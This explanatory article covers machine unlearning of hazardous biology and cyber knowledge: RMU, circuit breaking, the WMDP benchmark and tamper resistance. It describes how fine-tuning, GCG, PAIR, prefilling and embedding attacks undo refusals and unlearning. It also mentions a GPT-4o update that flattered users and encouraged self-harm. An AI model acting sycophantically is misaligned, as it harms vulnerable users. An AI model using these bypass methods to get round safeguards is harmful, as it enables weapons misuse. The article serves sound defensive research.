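# Machine unlearning as a defence against harmful retrieval, and its weakness to tampering

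## Hazardous knowledge, unlearning and tampering

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. It began as a way to protect privacy. European data-protection law lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and companies that had trained a model on such data wanted to comply without discarding the model. Researchers have since applied unlearning to hazardous knowledge, such as biology and chemistry that might help someone build a weapon. For this use, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as a system that can neither express nor use the forgotten material and that performs as well as before on everything else. Current methods come fairly close to this goal when the model is left as released, but anyone who can alter its weights can usually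 restore the material with a little further training.

### How a model comes to hold hazardous knowledge

A language model is a stack of layers containing a very large set of numbers called weights. Text enters as lists of numbers. Each layer combines the lists it receives with its own weights and passes the result on, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The intermediate results are called activations. The model computes them anew for each piece of text, using the same weights every time.

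Developers set the weights mainly by pretraining. The training program feeds the model a passage, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right tokens more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, many of them from the web. The procedure is the same for hazardous and harmless text, so a virology paper shapes the weights in the same way as a recipe. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that it is hard to remove afterwards. A model may not need hazardous text in its training data. Barez and colleagues warn that it may rebuild a dangerous procedure from harmless chemistry or biology that it has kept.

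Fine-tuning continues the same process on a much smaller, chosen set of texts. In each step, the program runs a batch of texts through the model, computes the loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions were), finds which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves it slightly that way. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. A typical batch for a small experiment is 16 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or about 33,000 tokens per step.

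Developers also fine-tune models on examples of refusals to teach them to decline dangerous requests. This changes what a model outputs after a dangerous question but does little to change the weights that encode the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning tends to lay a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning revives them. An early result fits this account well. In 2023, Qi and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to drop its refusals by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model chemistry, so any chemistry it could then explain must already have been in the weights.

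### Answers from memory and answers from the prompt

A model can give out hazardous information from its weights, as in a closed-book exam, or from text in its prompt, as in an open-book exam. Drawing on the prompt is also known as in-context retrieval. A search tool makes this possible automatically by pasting web pages into the prompt.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses animals to illustrate how a model can regain unlearned knowledge from a prompt. Suppose a model has the concepts of ears, eyes, a tail, bigness, stripes and galloping. Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped thing that gallops is a zebra. The developer wants to forbid the subject of tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model can then no longer say what a tiger looks like without reference material. But if the user pastes in a line from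 a field guide saying that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers about as well as before. It still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", which the developer cannot remove without damaging what the model can do with zebras and house cats.

This holds no matter how well the unlearning works. A model trained without the word "tiger" would read the field guide just as easily, so Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. But if the model's weights are public, users can switch those filters off.

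To measure the two routes separately, O'Brien and colleagues built a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked a model each question twice, once without the abstract and once with it in the prompt. Since the questions are identical, the difference between the two scores measures how much the model gains from having the abstract.

The practical importance of the open-book route is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a person who can run a search could read the results without a model, which limits how much the model adds. Casper and colleagues suggest that unlearning may also make a model worse at using a search tool, because human experts search the web for technical answers better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

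### What unlearning aims at, and what developers settle for

Unlearning had a formal ideal before it was used for safety. The training data is divided into a forget set, which the model should forget, and a retain set, which is everything else. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines exact unlearning as a procedure whose result is indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. In the animal example, the forget set would be every training document about tigers, and the result would be compared with a model that had never seen any of them. Because training is partly random, the definition compares probability distributions over possible models rather than two particular models.

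Approximate unlearning asks only that the two distributions lie within some tolerance of each other. A common version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. It requires that, for every set of outcomes S,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning again. As they grow, the unlearned model may differ more and more from the retrained one.

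The most obvious reason to settle for approximate unlearning is the cost of exact unlearning. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data is exact by construction, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that it is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. SISA, an exact method that requires less computation, divides the training data into parts and saves intermediate copies of the model, so that a deletion requires redoing only some of the training. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that even this overhead is prohibitive for large language models.

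Knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule is harder to remove than a person's medical record, because it is a pattern that a model picks up across many documents rather than a definite item in the training data. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can delete a particular paper on designing viruses before training, but has no obvious way to turn the broader aim of removing hazardous knowledge into a list of things to delete. Even a complete retraining, whatever the cost, would guarantee nothing about outputs, because models generalise beyond their training data.

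In safety work, the forget set is usually a sample of texts on the dangerous subject, and the retain set is a sample of ordinary text on which the model should behave as before. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used 1,600 short passages from biology papers as the forget set and up to 1,600 passages of Wikipedia text as the retain set. Researchers doing this kind of work have no retrained model for comparison, so they check whether the unlearned model now fails questions on the subject.

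Yoon and colleagues think that such work should not be called unlearning. A model that refuses everything, or outputs nonsense whenever viruses come up, does very well on a test that counts failed answers. It may even score lower than a retrained model, which would still get some questions partly right by general reasoning. Yoon and colleagues would call these methods suppression, obfuscation or refusal, depending on how they work. They have a point about the definition, though the broad usage has stuck. Matching a retrained model is also not quite what a safety team wants, since a team worried about weapons would like the capability gone even where a retrained model would have kept it. The distinction still matters for safety, because a capability that has only been suppressed is still in the weights, where someone else could recover it.

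### Who can tamper with a model

Tampering means changing a model's weights or activations rather than its prompts. People have the most freedom to tamper with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They can fine-tune the model, delete parts of it, or alter its activations while it runs, and the developer can't see what they do. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer also can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. When outside evaluators found in 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI was able to return to an earlier version only because the weights were on its own servers.

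Someone who steals a closed model's weights is in much the same position as someone who downloads an open model. The developer's filters and monitoring run on the developer's machines, so only safeguards built into the weights still apply.

Customers of a fine-tuning service can do less than people who hold a model's weights. They upload example texts, and the company trains a private copy of its model on them. Qi and colleagues still managed to tamper with GPT-3.5 this way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses results of this kind to argue that restricting open weights does not solve the deeper problem, since most commercial providers offer fine-tuning. The argument has weakened since the paper was published in April, at least for one large provider. In May OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and existing customers will not be able to start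 new jobs from January 6, 2027. Providers can also inspect what customers upload, although Casper and colleagues still list reliably detecting disguised harmful data as an open problem.

Tampering is not always hostile. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to restore a suppressed capability, usually with texts on the forbidden subject. Benign fine-tuning uses unrelated, harmless text, as when a firm adapts a model to its own documents. It can also undo safeguards, and O'Brien and colleagues describe it as an attack that requires exceptionally few resources, because it needs no specialist data.

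Hardware is seldom much of an obstacle to tampering. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a great deal of memory for the largest models. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which avoids most of that. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀, adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. For a square matrix 12,288 numbers wide, as in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 4 (B has four columns and A four rows) adjusts about 98,000. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune the whole of GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

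Despite this saving, LoRA loses little effectiveness when the training dataset is small. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and fell behind only when the data exceeded what its low-rank matrices could store. Attacks of a few dozen or a few hundred training steps are well within the range where LoRA matches full fine-tuning.

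### Resistance to how much?

Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, safeguards can differ only in how much work it takes to undo them. A model's tamper resistance is therefore the amount of tampering, in steps, tokens or computing power, needed to restore a suppressed capability to a stated level.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's resistance to a fine-tuning attack as the smallest number of steps t after which the expected loss on the attacker's texts is at or below a threshold ε. The attack is specified in advance by the texts to train on, the weights to update, the update rule and the step size. In experiments the threshold is more often a score, such as a given accuracy on a four-option test where guessing yields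 25%. If an attacker can choose among several attacks, the model's resistance is the number of steps the fastest one needs. Testing a single attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the model's real resistance, because another attack may be faster.

Rosati and colleagues show that the choice of attack matters greatly. Two models can give identical outputs on every prompt and still need different numbers of steps under the same attack. The researchers also construct a model whose internal representation carries no information about the forbidden answers but that still recovers them in one step. This is possible because the construction leaves the model's underlying features in place. In the animal example, a model with no knowledge of tigers that still has the features "cat", "big" and "striped" needs to learn very little to recover the concept.

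Calling a model "resistant" therefore tells readers almost nothing unless the attacker's budget is stated, and published budgets vary widely. Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands of training examples or more, but the highest figure Casper and colleagues could find in independent tests was several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous text from their models' training data, then attacked the models for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

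Even the largest of these budgets requires little time or money. The attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They doubt that anyone can yet make models resistant enough to tampering to pose a real barrier to misuse. Collecting suitable texts might delay an attacker longer than the training itself, but they consider that unclear too.

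## RMU, tested on biology and cybersecurity questions

Developers need a way to measure hazardous knowledge in a model before they can remove it, and until 2024 most tests were private. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released a public test and a new unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Researchers still use both widely. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are a "proxy" because they cover knowledge close to weapons-making but leave out the most dangerous material.

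### What the questions stand in for

The benchmark has 3,668 questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000. They started from threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would go through, and asked what the attacker would need to know at each stage. In biology, the stages run from the first idea, through designing, building and testing an agent, to releasing it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

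A public list of the most dangerous facts in biology would be a hazard, so Li and colleagues asked about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. For example, research on making known viruses more transmissible is a precursor to designing new ones, so they expected a model that lost its knowledge of that research to lose much of its knowledge of designing new viruses too. Many questions would look ordinary to a biologist. One question is about which viral vectors deliver genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is everyday knowledge in gene therapy. Experts removed questions they considered sensitive, two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls.

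Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish and tested Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, on them. It scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on more sensitive ones of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about whether a model could help someone in a laboratory. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help much, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

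### Scoring well without the knowledge

The scoring program takes the model's choice to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) defines accuracy on this benchmark as the share of questions on which that choice is correct. This method always produces a choice, even if the model would produce nonsense when left to write freely. A score near 25% may therefore mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or only that something has disrupted its processing of the question.

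A score well above 25% is ambiguous too. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, the biology part. They also found that three language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the four options without the question. The highest scorer, Llama 3.3 70B, reportedly has training data that ends before the benchmark came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. All three models answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. If they had guessed independently and at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

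O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. A model they trained on unfiltered data scored 52.8% on the full set, 73.3% on the dropped questions and 43.2% on the rest. They also built a version of 1,076 questions that scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options.

The cybersecurity part may have the same flaw. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looks at 21 questions on which an attack raised an unlearned model's accuracy. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of them (52%), compared with one of the seven questions (14%) on which the attack did not help. This is only a hint, because the samples are so small.

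Li and colleagues list other limitations of WMDP. They drew many biology questions from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may answer by recalling a sentence without understanding the subject. The questions also stay fixed as threats change. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety after unlearning.

### How RMU changes a model

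RMU is a form of fine-tuning, but its loss depends on activations at one layer inside the model instead of on the tokens the model predicts. The loss has two terms:

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

Here h(t) is the list of activations for token t in the model under training, and h₀(t) is the same list in a frozen copy of the original. The notation ‖·‖² denotes squared distance. The vector u has length one and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets how far along that direction the target lies. The forget term pulls activations on hazardous text towards the target, while the retain term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. The number α sets the weight of the retain term.

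Suppose each token has only two activations. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token in a virology paper starts at (1, −2), and its forget loss is (1 − 6)² + (−2 − 8)² = 125. A token in a Wikipedia article about bridges starts at (2, 1), and its retain loss is zero because training has not yet changed its activations.

After some training, the virology token has moved to (5, 6), and its loss is 1 + 4 = 5. Because the same weights process both texts, the bridge token has also moved, to (2.1, 0.9), for a loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With α at 1,200, the value Li and colleagues chose for Zephyr-7B, the total is 5 + 1,200 × 0.02 = 29, which is far below 125, so the change is an improvement. If the bridge token had moved to (2.3, 0.7), the retain term alone would have been 216, and the total would have gone up.

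A second virology token might start at (3, 0). Its target is also (6, 8), so if training succeeded completely, both tokens would end at the same point. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as collapsing the forget set's activations to a single point. The paper proposes a gentler method, PINT, which only requires that the last layer's activations carry no information about the next token and leaves other differences between passages alone.

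The target in the example is also much longer than the original activations, with a length of 10 compared with about 2.2 for the first virology token. Li and colleagues think this increase in length causes most of RMU's effect, because later layers have trouble processing such large activations. In Yi-34B, a larger model, activations on hazardous text grew sharply after about 200 training steps.

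RMU changes a small part of the model. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues computed the loss at layer 7 and updated only the MLP weights in layers 5 to 7. They believed the model stores knowledge in its MLP blocks. They tried between 150 and 500 updates.

The right value of c depends on the model and the layer, because activation lengths vary between them. Li and colleagues used 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 at layer 15 of Yi-34B. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) examines how this choice affects the result. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a later variant, Adaptive RMU, which sets each target's length by multiplying the length of the original activation by a constant. With a constant of 4, the virology token at (1, −2) would get a target about 8.9 long, and the one at (3, 0) would get a target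 12 long.

### An earlier version called CUT

Two question counts are in circulation for *The WMDP Benchmark*. The Center for AI Safety announced the project under that title with 4,157 questions and an unlearning method called CUT. The final paper and the public benchmark have 3,668 questions, and the method is RMU.

CUT had a more intuitive rationale. Its direction came from the model's own activations on two kinds of prompt, one that cast the model as a novice in a hazardous subject and one that cast it as an expert:

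u = [h(novice) − h(expert)] / ‖h(novice) − h(expert)‖

If the novice prompt gave (2, 1) and the expert prompt gave (−1, 5), the difference would be (3, −4) and u would be (0.6, −0.8). Pushing activations in this direction was meant to make the model process hazardous text as a novice would.

Li and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately and found that the gain came from making the activations longer. They got the same performance when they replaced the novice direction with a random one and kept the length. So the simpler method does not meaningfully turn an expert into a novice, and its success is not evidence that the model has a "novice" state to return to.

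### The forget and retain sets

Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general ability. For biology, the forget set was a collection of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, including those the test questions were based on. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had a language model select the passages with the most detailed content on cyberattacks.

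They did not train on the questions themselves, because they wanted the method to remove a whole subject from limited samples. The biology questions are a fairly easy test of that aim, since they and the forget set come from the same papers. However, *SHRED* (2026), which introduces a method that suppresses specific memorised tokens, notes that the released forget texts do not contain every concept in the questions. A method that works only on what the texts contain will miss some of those concepts.

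The retain set was general Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology papers and ordinary programming material for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set. When the two sets were similar, the retain term tended to restore the knowledge that the forget term was removing.

### Results on the models as released

In the first version of the paper, CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. In the final version, RMU gave similar results on three models. The table gives Li and colleagues' results before and after unlearning, in per cent. The last four rows are individual MMLU subjects.

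| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
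| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

The models also remained usable for conversation after RMU. Zephyr-7B's score on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies, fell only from 7.33 to 7.10. SCRUB, the best of three older methods on WMDP-Bio, left the WMDP-Bio score at 43.8% and lowered the MT-Bench score to 1.43.

This is a strong result by the benchmark's standard. But after RMU, all three models scored lower on WMDP-Bio than they would have by always picking the longest answer. A model that had only lost its knowledge of virology could still use cues such as answer length. RMU has therefore probably disrupted how the models process the questions, as well as removing knowledge of the answers.

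In one of two attempts to find the missing knowledge, Li and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's activations. They trained probes at every layer on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, so the researchers concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

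Another test used GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model give a chosen answer when added to the prompt. The original Yi-34B refused one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, but the search got past both refusals in fewer than 50 steps. With RMU applied, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one graphics processor.

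Two prompts are a very small sample. Both experiments also left the model's weights unchanged, and RMU had changed only three layers. Li and colleagues concede that for this reason RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and later attacks supported this doubt. The probes can't show that the knowledge is gone either, since the model that Rosati and colleagues constructed would pass the same test and still relearn the answers in one step.

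### Damage to neighbouring subjects

The overall loss on MMLU is only one point because most of the benchmark's dozens of subjects have nothing to do with weapons. The loss is concentrated in the few that do. Zephyr-7B's virology score fell to the level of guessing, and Yi-34B's fell slightly below it. Yi-34B also lost 38 points in computer security. The questions in both subjects are introductory, and a nursing student or a network administrator might need them answered.

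Part of the reason is that the retain set consists of text about subjects like bridges and football clubs, which does not train the model to preserve its knowledge of harmless virology. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), RMU is also very sensitive to keywords, and distorts the model's activations for every token after a hazardous concept appears in the prompt. A harmless question about vaccines could easily contain such a keyword.

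Li and colleagues saw the same problem outside weapons research. They used RMU to remove three ordinary subjects from Zephyr-7B and tested it on a related subject each time. Removing economics lowered its econometrics score by 4.4 points, and removing physics lowered its mathematics score by 5.4 points. Removing law did far more damage, lowering its score in jurisprudence, which they had meant to keep, from 71.3% to 37.0%.

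Later researchers have tried to make the method more selective. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for pushing activations in a random direction without regard to what they represent. It instead proposes estimating how important each activation is to the forget set, then setting larger targets for the important ones. This might spare more of the neighbouring knowledge, but it can do little to separate a harmless question from a dangerous one when both rely on the same activations.

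### Side effects of the chosen direction

Li and colleagues found that the direction hardly matters for forgetting, but it can matter a good deal for the model's other behaviour. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, start from the idea that models represent some concepts, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment, as directions in their activations. They think a large random vector works by adding noise that drowns out the hazardous knowledge. They suspected that a vector in a concept's direction would drown it out just as well, but with a meaningful signal that would also change the model's behaviour.

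To test this for truthfulness, they trained a classifier to distinguish activations on true answers from those on false ones, then shifted forget-set activations along the direction that best separated the two. Their loss differs slightly from RMU's because each token's target is its original activation plus c·u, so activations on different passages keep some of their differences. In the earlier example, (1, −2) would move to (7, 6) and (3, 0) to (9, 8).

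Both kinds of direction removed the hazardous knowledge, as measured by WMDP. Mistral-7B's score fell from 55.7% to 25.5% with a random direction and to 25.0% with the truthfulness direction. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the truthfulness direction raised one multiple-choice score from 42.6% to 49.9%, while the random direction left it almost unchanged at 42.9%. Both directions lowered the MMLU score by about six points.

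The effect can also make a model worse at tasks far from biology. Zephyr-7B originally recognised 82.5% of the negative sentences in a sentiment test. After unlearning with a direction that pointed from negative to positive sentiment, it recognised 43.9% and labelled another 44.9% as positive. With a random direction, it still recognised 77.1%. The change occurred even though the forget set was about biology and hacking and the retain term was meant to protect everything else. Dang and colleagues see this as both a possible tool and a hidden risk. A developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU could miss such a change.

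Random directions seem safer in this respect because they are unlikely to match any particular concept. Dang and colleagues prove that if u is equally likely to point anywhere in d dimensions, its overlap with a given concept direction exceeds a small number ε with probability of at most

2·exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, that is less than three in a billion. But the original RMU does not quite satisfy the assumption. Li and colleagues drew every entry of u between 0 and 1, and in high dimensions any two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 (1 would mean the same direction). RMU's directions are therefore confined to a small region, and the proof doesn't rule out that some concept lies near that region.

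Noise may make the model answer incoherently. For a user with a legitimate question, gibberish is less helpful than a refusal, and it doesn't show that the topic is restricted. Dang and colleagues mention ReVa, a variant of RMU that replaces the random vector with one associated with refusal, so that the model's responses more honestly reflect what it won't answer.

### A safeguard for closed models

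Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for companies that keep their weights private. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's refusal training. It would be of little use against an unlearned model, because the model would no longer have the answer.

Because unlearning also removes useful knowledge, Li and colleagues proposed two tiers of access. Ordinary users would get the unlearned model. Approved users, such as virologists, security professionals and people testing the model for dangers, would get the original under strict conditions. The model's provider would have to verify who its customers are and what they intend, as banks do. OpenAI had already done something similar by giving some outside testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards.

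Tiered access matters most for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Li and colleagues thought biology was better suited to unlearning, because some biological knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, could be removed with little loss to medicine. But their virology scores suggest that RMU is not precise enough to remove only that knowledge.

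A newer approach could make two tiers easier to run. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and redirects activations only when a prompt resembles the forbidden material. The company could skip this step for approved users. The knowledge stays in the weights, so the method is meant only for models that the company serves itself.

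Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning can undo RMU. They applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr-7B is based, then trained it on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss levelled off, and it regained its performance on WMDP-Cyber. They did not consider this a failure for closed models, because a company can run the unlearning again after a customer has fine-tuned the model and before it goes into use. That is reasonable in principle, but their experiment tested fine-tuning after unlearning, so it does not show how well a second round of unlearning would work.

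For open-weight models there is no such second round. Li and colleagues said that RMU could prevent misuse of a model as released, but that anyone with the weights could "trivially" restore the knowledge. More recent results support this. *SHRED* reports that, in a test on facts about invented authors, 200 steps of training on 40 of the forgotten examples raised an RMU model's recall by 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the recall of a model that had never seen the facts by only 0.05. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from knowledge that RMU had left in place. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this fragility to RMU making its changes largely along the directions in which the model's activations vary most, where further training can easily reverse them.

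## Circuit breaking, and whether it stops a model using hazardous text in its prompt

RMU pushes a model's activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random target. Several of the researchers behind it later developed circuit breaking, which requires only that those activations stop resembling the original model's. Zou, Phan and colleagues designed it to stop models from writing harmful answers of any kind (*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, 2024).

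Circuit breaking can stop a model from using hazardous text in its prompt, which removing knowledge can't do. In O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, models with circuit breaking failed questions whose answers were in the prompt, while models that had never learned the biology answered them well. But fine-tuning removed the protection, so it offers little where people can change the weights.

### The circuit-breaking loss

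Developers had mostly relied on refusal training and on adversarial training, in which they find prompts that defeat a model's safeguards and train the model to withstand them. Attackers can always look for a new prompt, but whichever one they find, the model still has to compute activations that represent the harmful content before it can write that content. Zou and colleagues reasoned that training a model to disrupt those activations should also protect it against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

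The method needs a forget set of harmful text, a retain set of harmless text and two copies of the model. One copy stays frozen. The other has low-rank adapters, the small trainable matrices that LoRA adds to a model's weights. At each step, the training program runs the same passages through both copies and compares their activations at chosen layers. If h(t) is the list of activations for token t in the copy under training, and h₀(t) is the same list in the frozen copy, the two losses are:

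L_forget = max(0, cos(h(t), h₀(t))) for tokens in the forget set

L_retain = ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖ for tokens in the retain set

The cosine of two lists a and b is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The forget loss therefore starts at 1 and reaches zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. The "max" stops the training from going further, which would have little point because flipping the sign of every number in a list preserves its information.

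Suppose again that each token has only two activations. A token in a virology paper starts at (3, 4). After some training it has moved to (0, 5), and the cosine between its original and current activations is (3×0 + 4×5) / (5×5) = 0.8. Later it reaches (−4, 3), where the cosine is (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0, so the forget loss is also zero. The forget loss depends only on direction, so it would also be zero at (−8, 6). A token in a harmless article has moved from (2, 1) to (2.3, 0.6), and its retain loss is the distance between those points, 0.5.

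The total loss is c_f·L_forget + c_r·L_retain, and the two weights change during training. At step s out of T,

c_f = α(1 − s/2T) and c_r = α·s/2T.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of their two main test models, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and T to 150. At step 15, c_f is 9.5 and c_r is 0.5, so a cosine of 0.8 adds 7.6 to the total and a drift of 0.5 adds only 0.25. By step 150 both weights are 5, and the same cosine and drift add 4 and 2.5. The training therefore focuses on disrupting the harmful activations at first and gives more weight to preserving the harmless ones later.

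Unlike RMU, circuit breaking doesn't specify where the activations should go, so the developer has no target length to tune. When Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss in their set-up, training did not converge. It did converge when the loss used a new random target at every step, provided all the target's entries were positive, but the resulting model was easier to attack.

They computed the loss at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters on all the linear layers from layer 0 to layer 20. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU. They preferred adapters to changing the weights directly because training was more stable and did less damage to harmless activations. With adapters, circuit breaking is a small correction added to the original weights, which still contain everything the model had learned.

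A language model without safeguards wrote the harmful text, which consisted of short requests and answers in many categories. In a model with good refusal training, a dangerous request in the training text might trigger a refusal instead of the activations that produce a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues found that they could avoid this by deleting the request and keeping the answer. For Llama-3, they also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would still turn down harmful requests in the ordinary way.

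### The results in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded before and after circuit breaking. In the PAIR attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the attack succeeds. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. In an embedding attack, the attacker directly adjusts the numbers that represent the input tokens.

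| Attack | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 → 4.9 | 12.4 → 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 → 11.2 | 44.5 → 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 → 23.3 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 → 4.9 | 84.9 → 3.3 |
| Embedding | 92.1 → 15.7 | 80.4 → 9.6 |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7 → 9.8 | 38.1 → 3.8 |

Circuit breaking did little harm to ordinary use. Mistral's MT-Bench score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3's from 8.05 to 8.00. On 500 harmless requests from real users, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% and Llama-3's from 2.2% to 6.2%. A version of Mistral with adversarial training had an average attack success rate of 31.7% and an MT-Bench score of 6.00, both worse than with circuit breaking.

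The method also worked on a model that could use tools. Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3 on 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email, and forced each answer to begin with the name of the tool. The model complied with 82% of the requests before circuit breaking and 14% afterwards.

These results now look too optimistic, because later tests found circuit breaking much easier to defeat, particularly when the tests changed the models' weights. Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations.

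### Latent adversarial training

Researchers often combine circuit breaking with latent adversarial training (LAT). Instead of using hostile prompts, as ordinary adversarial training does, LAT changes the model's internal ("latent") activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the change.

Each training step first holds the weights fixed and searches for a list of numbers δ that makes the unwanted behaviour more likely when added to the activations. It then leaves δ in place and updates the weights to suppress the behaviour again. O'Brien and colleagues applied this simulated attack at six layers, with four search steps per weight update.

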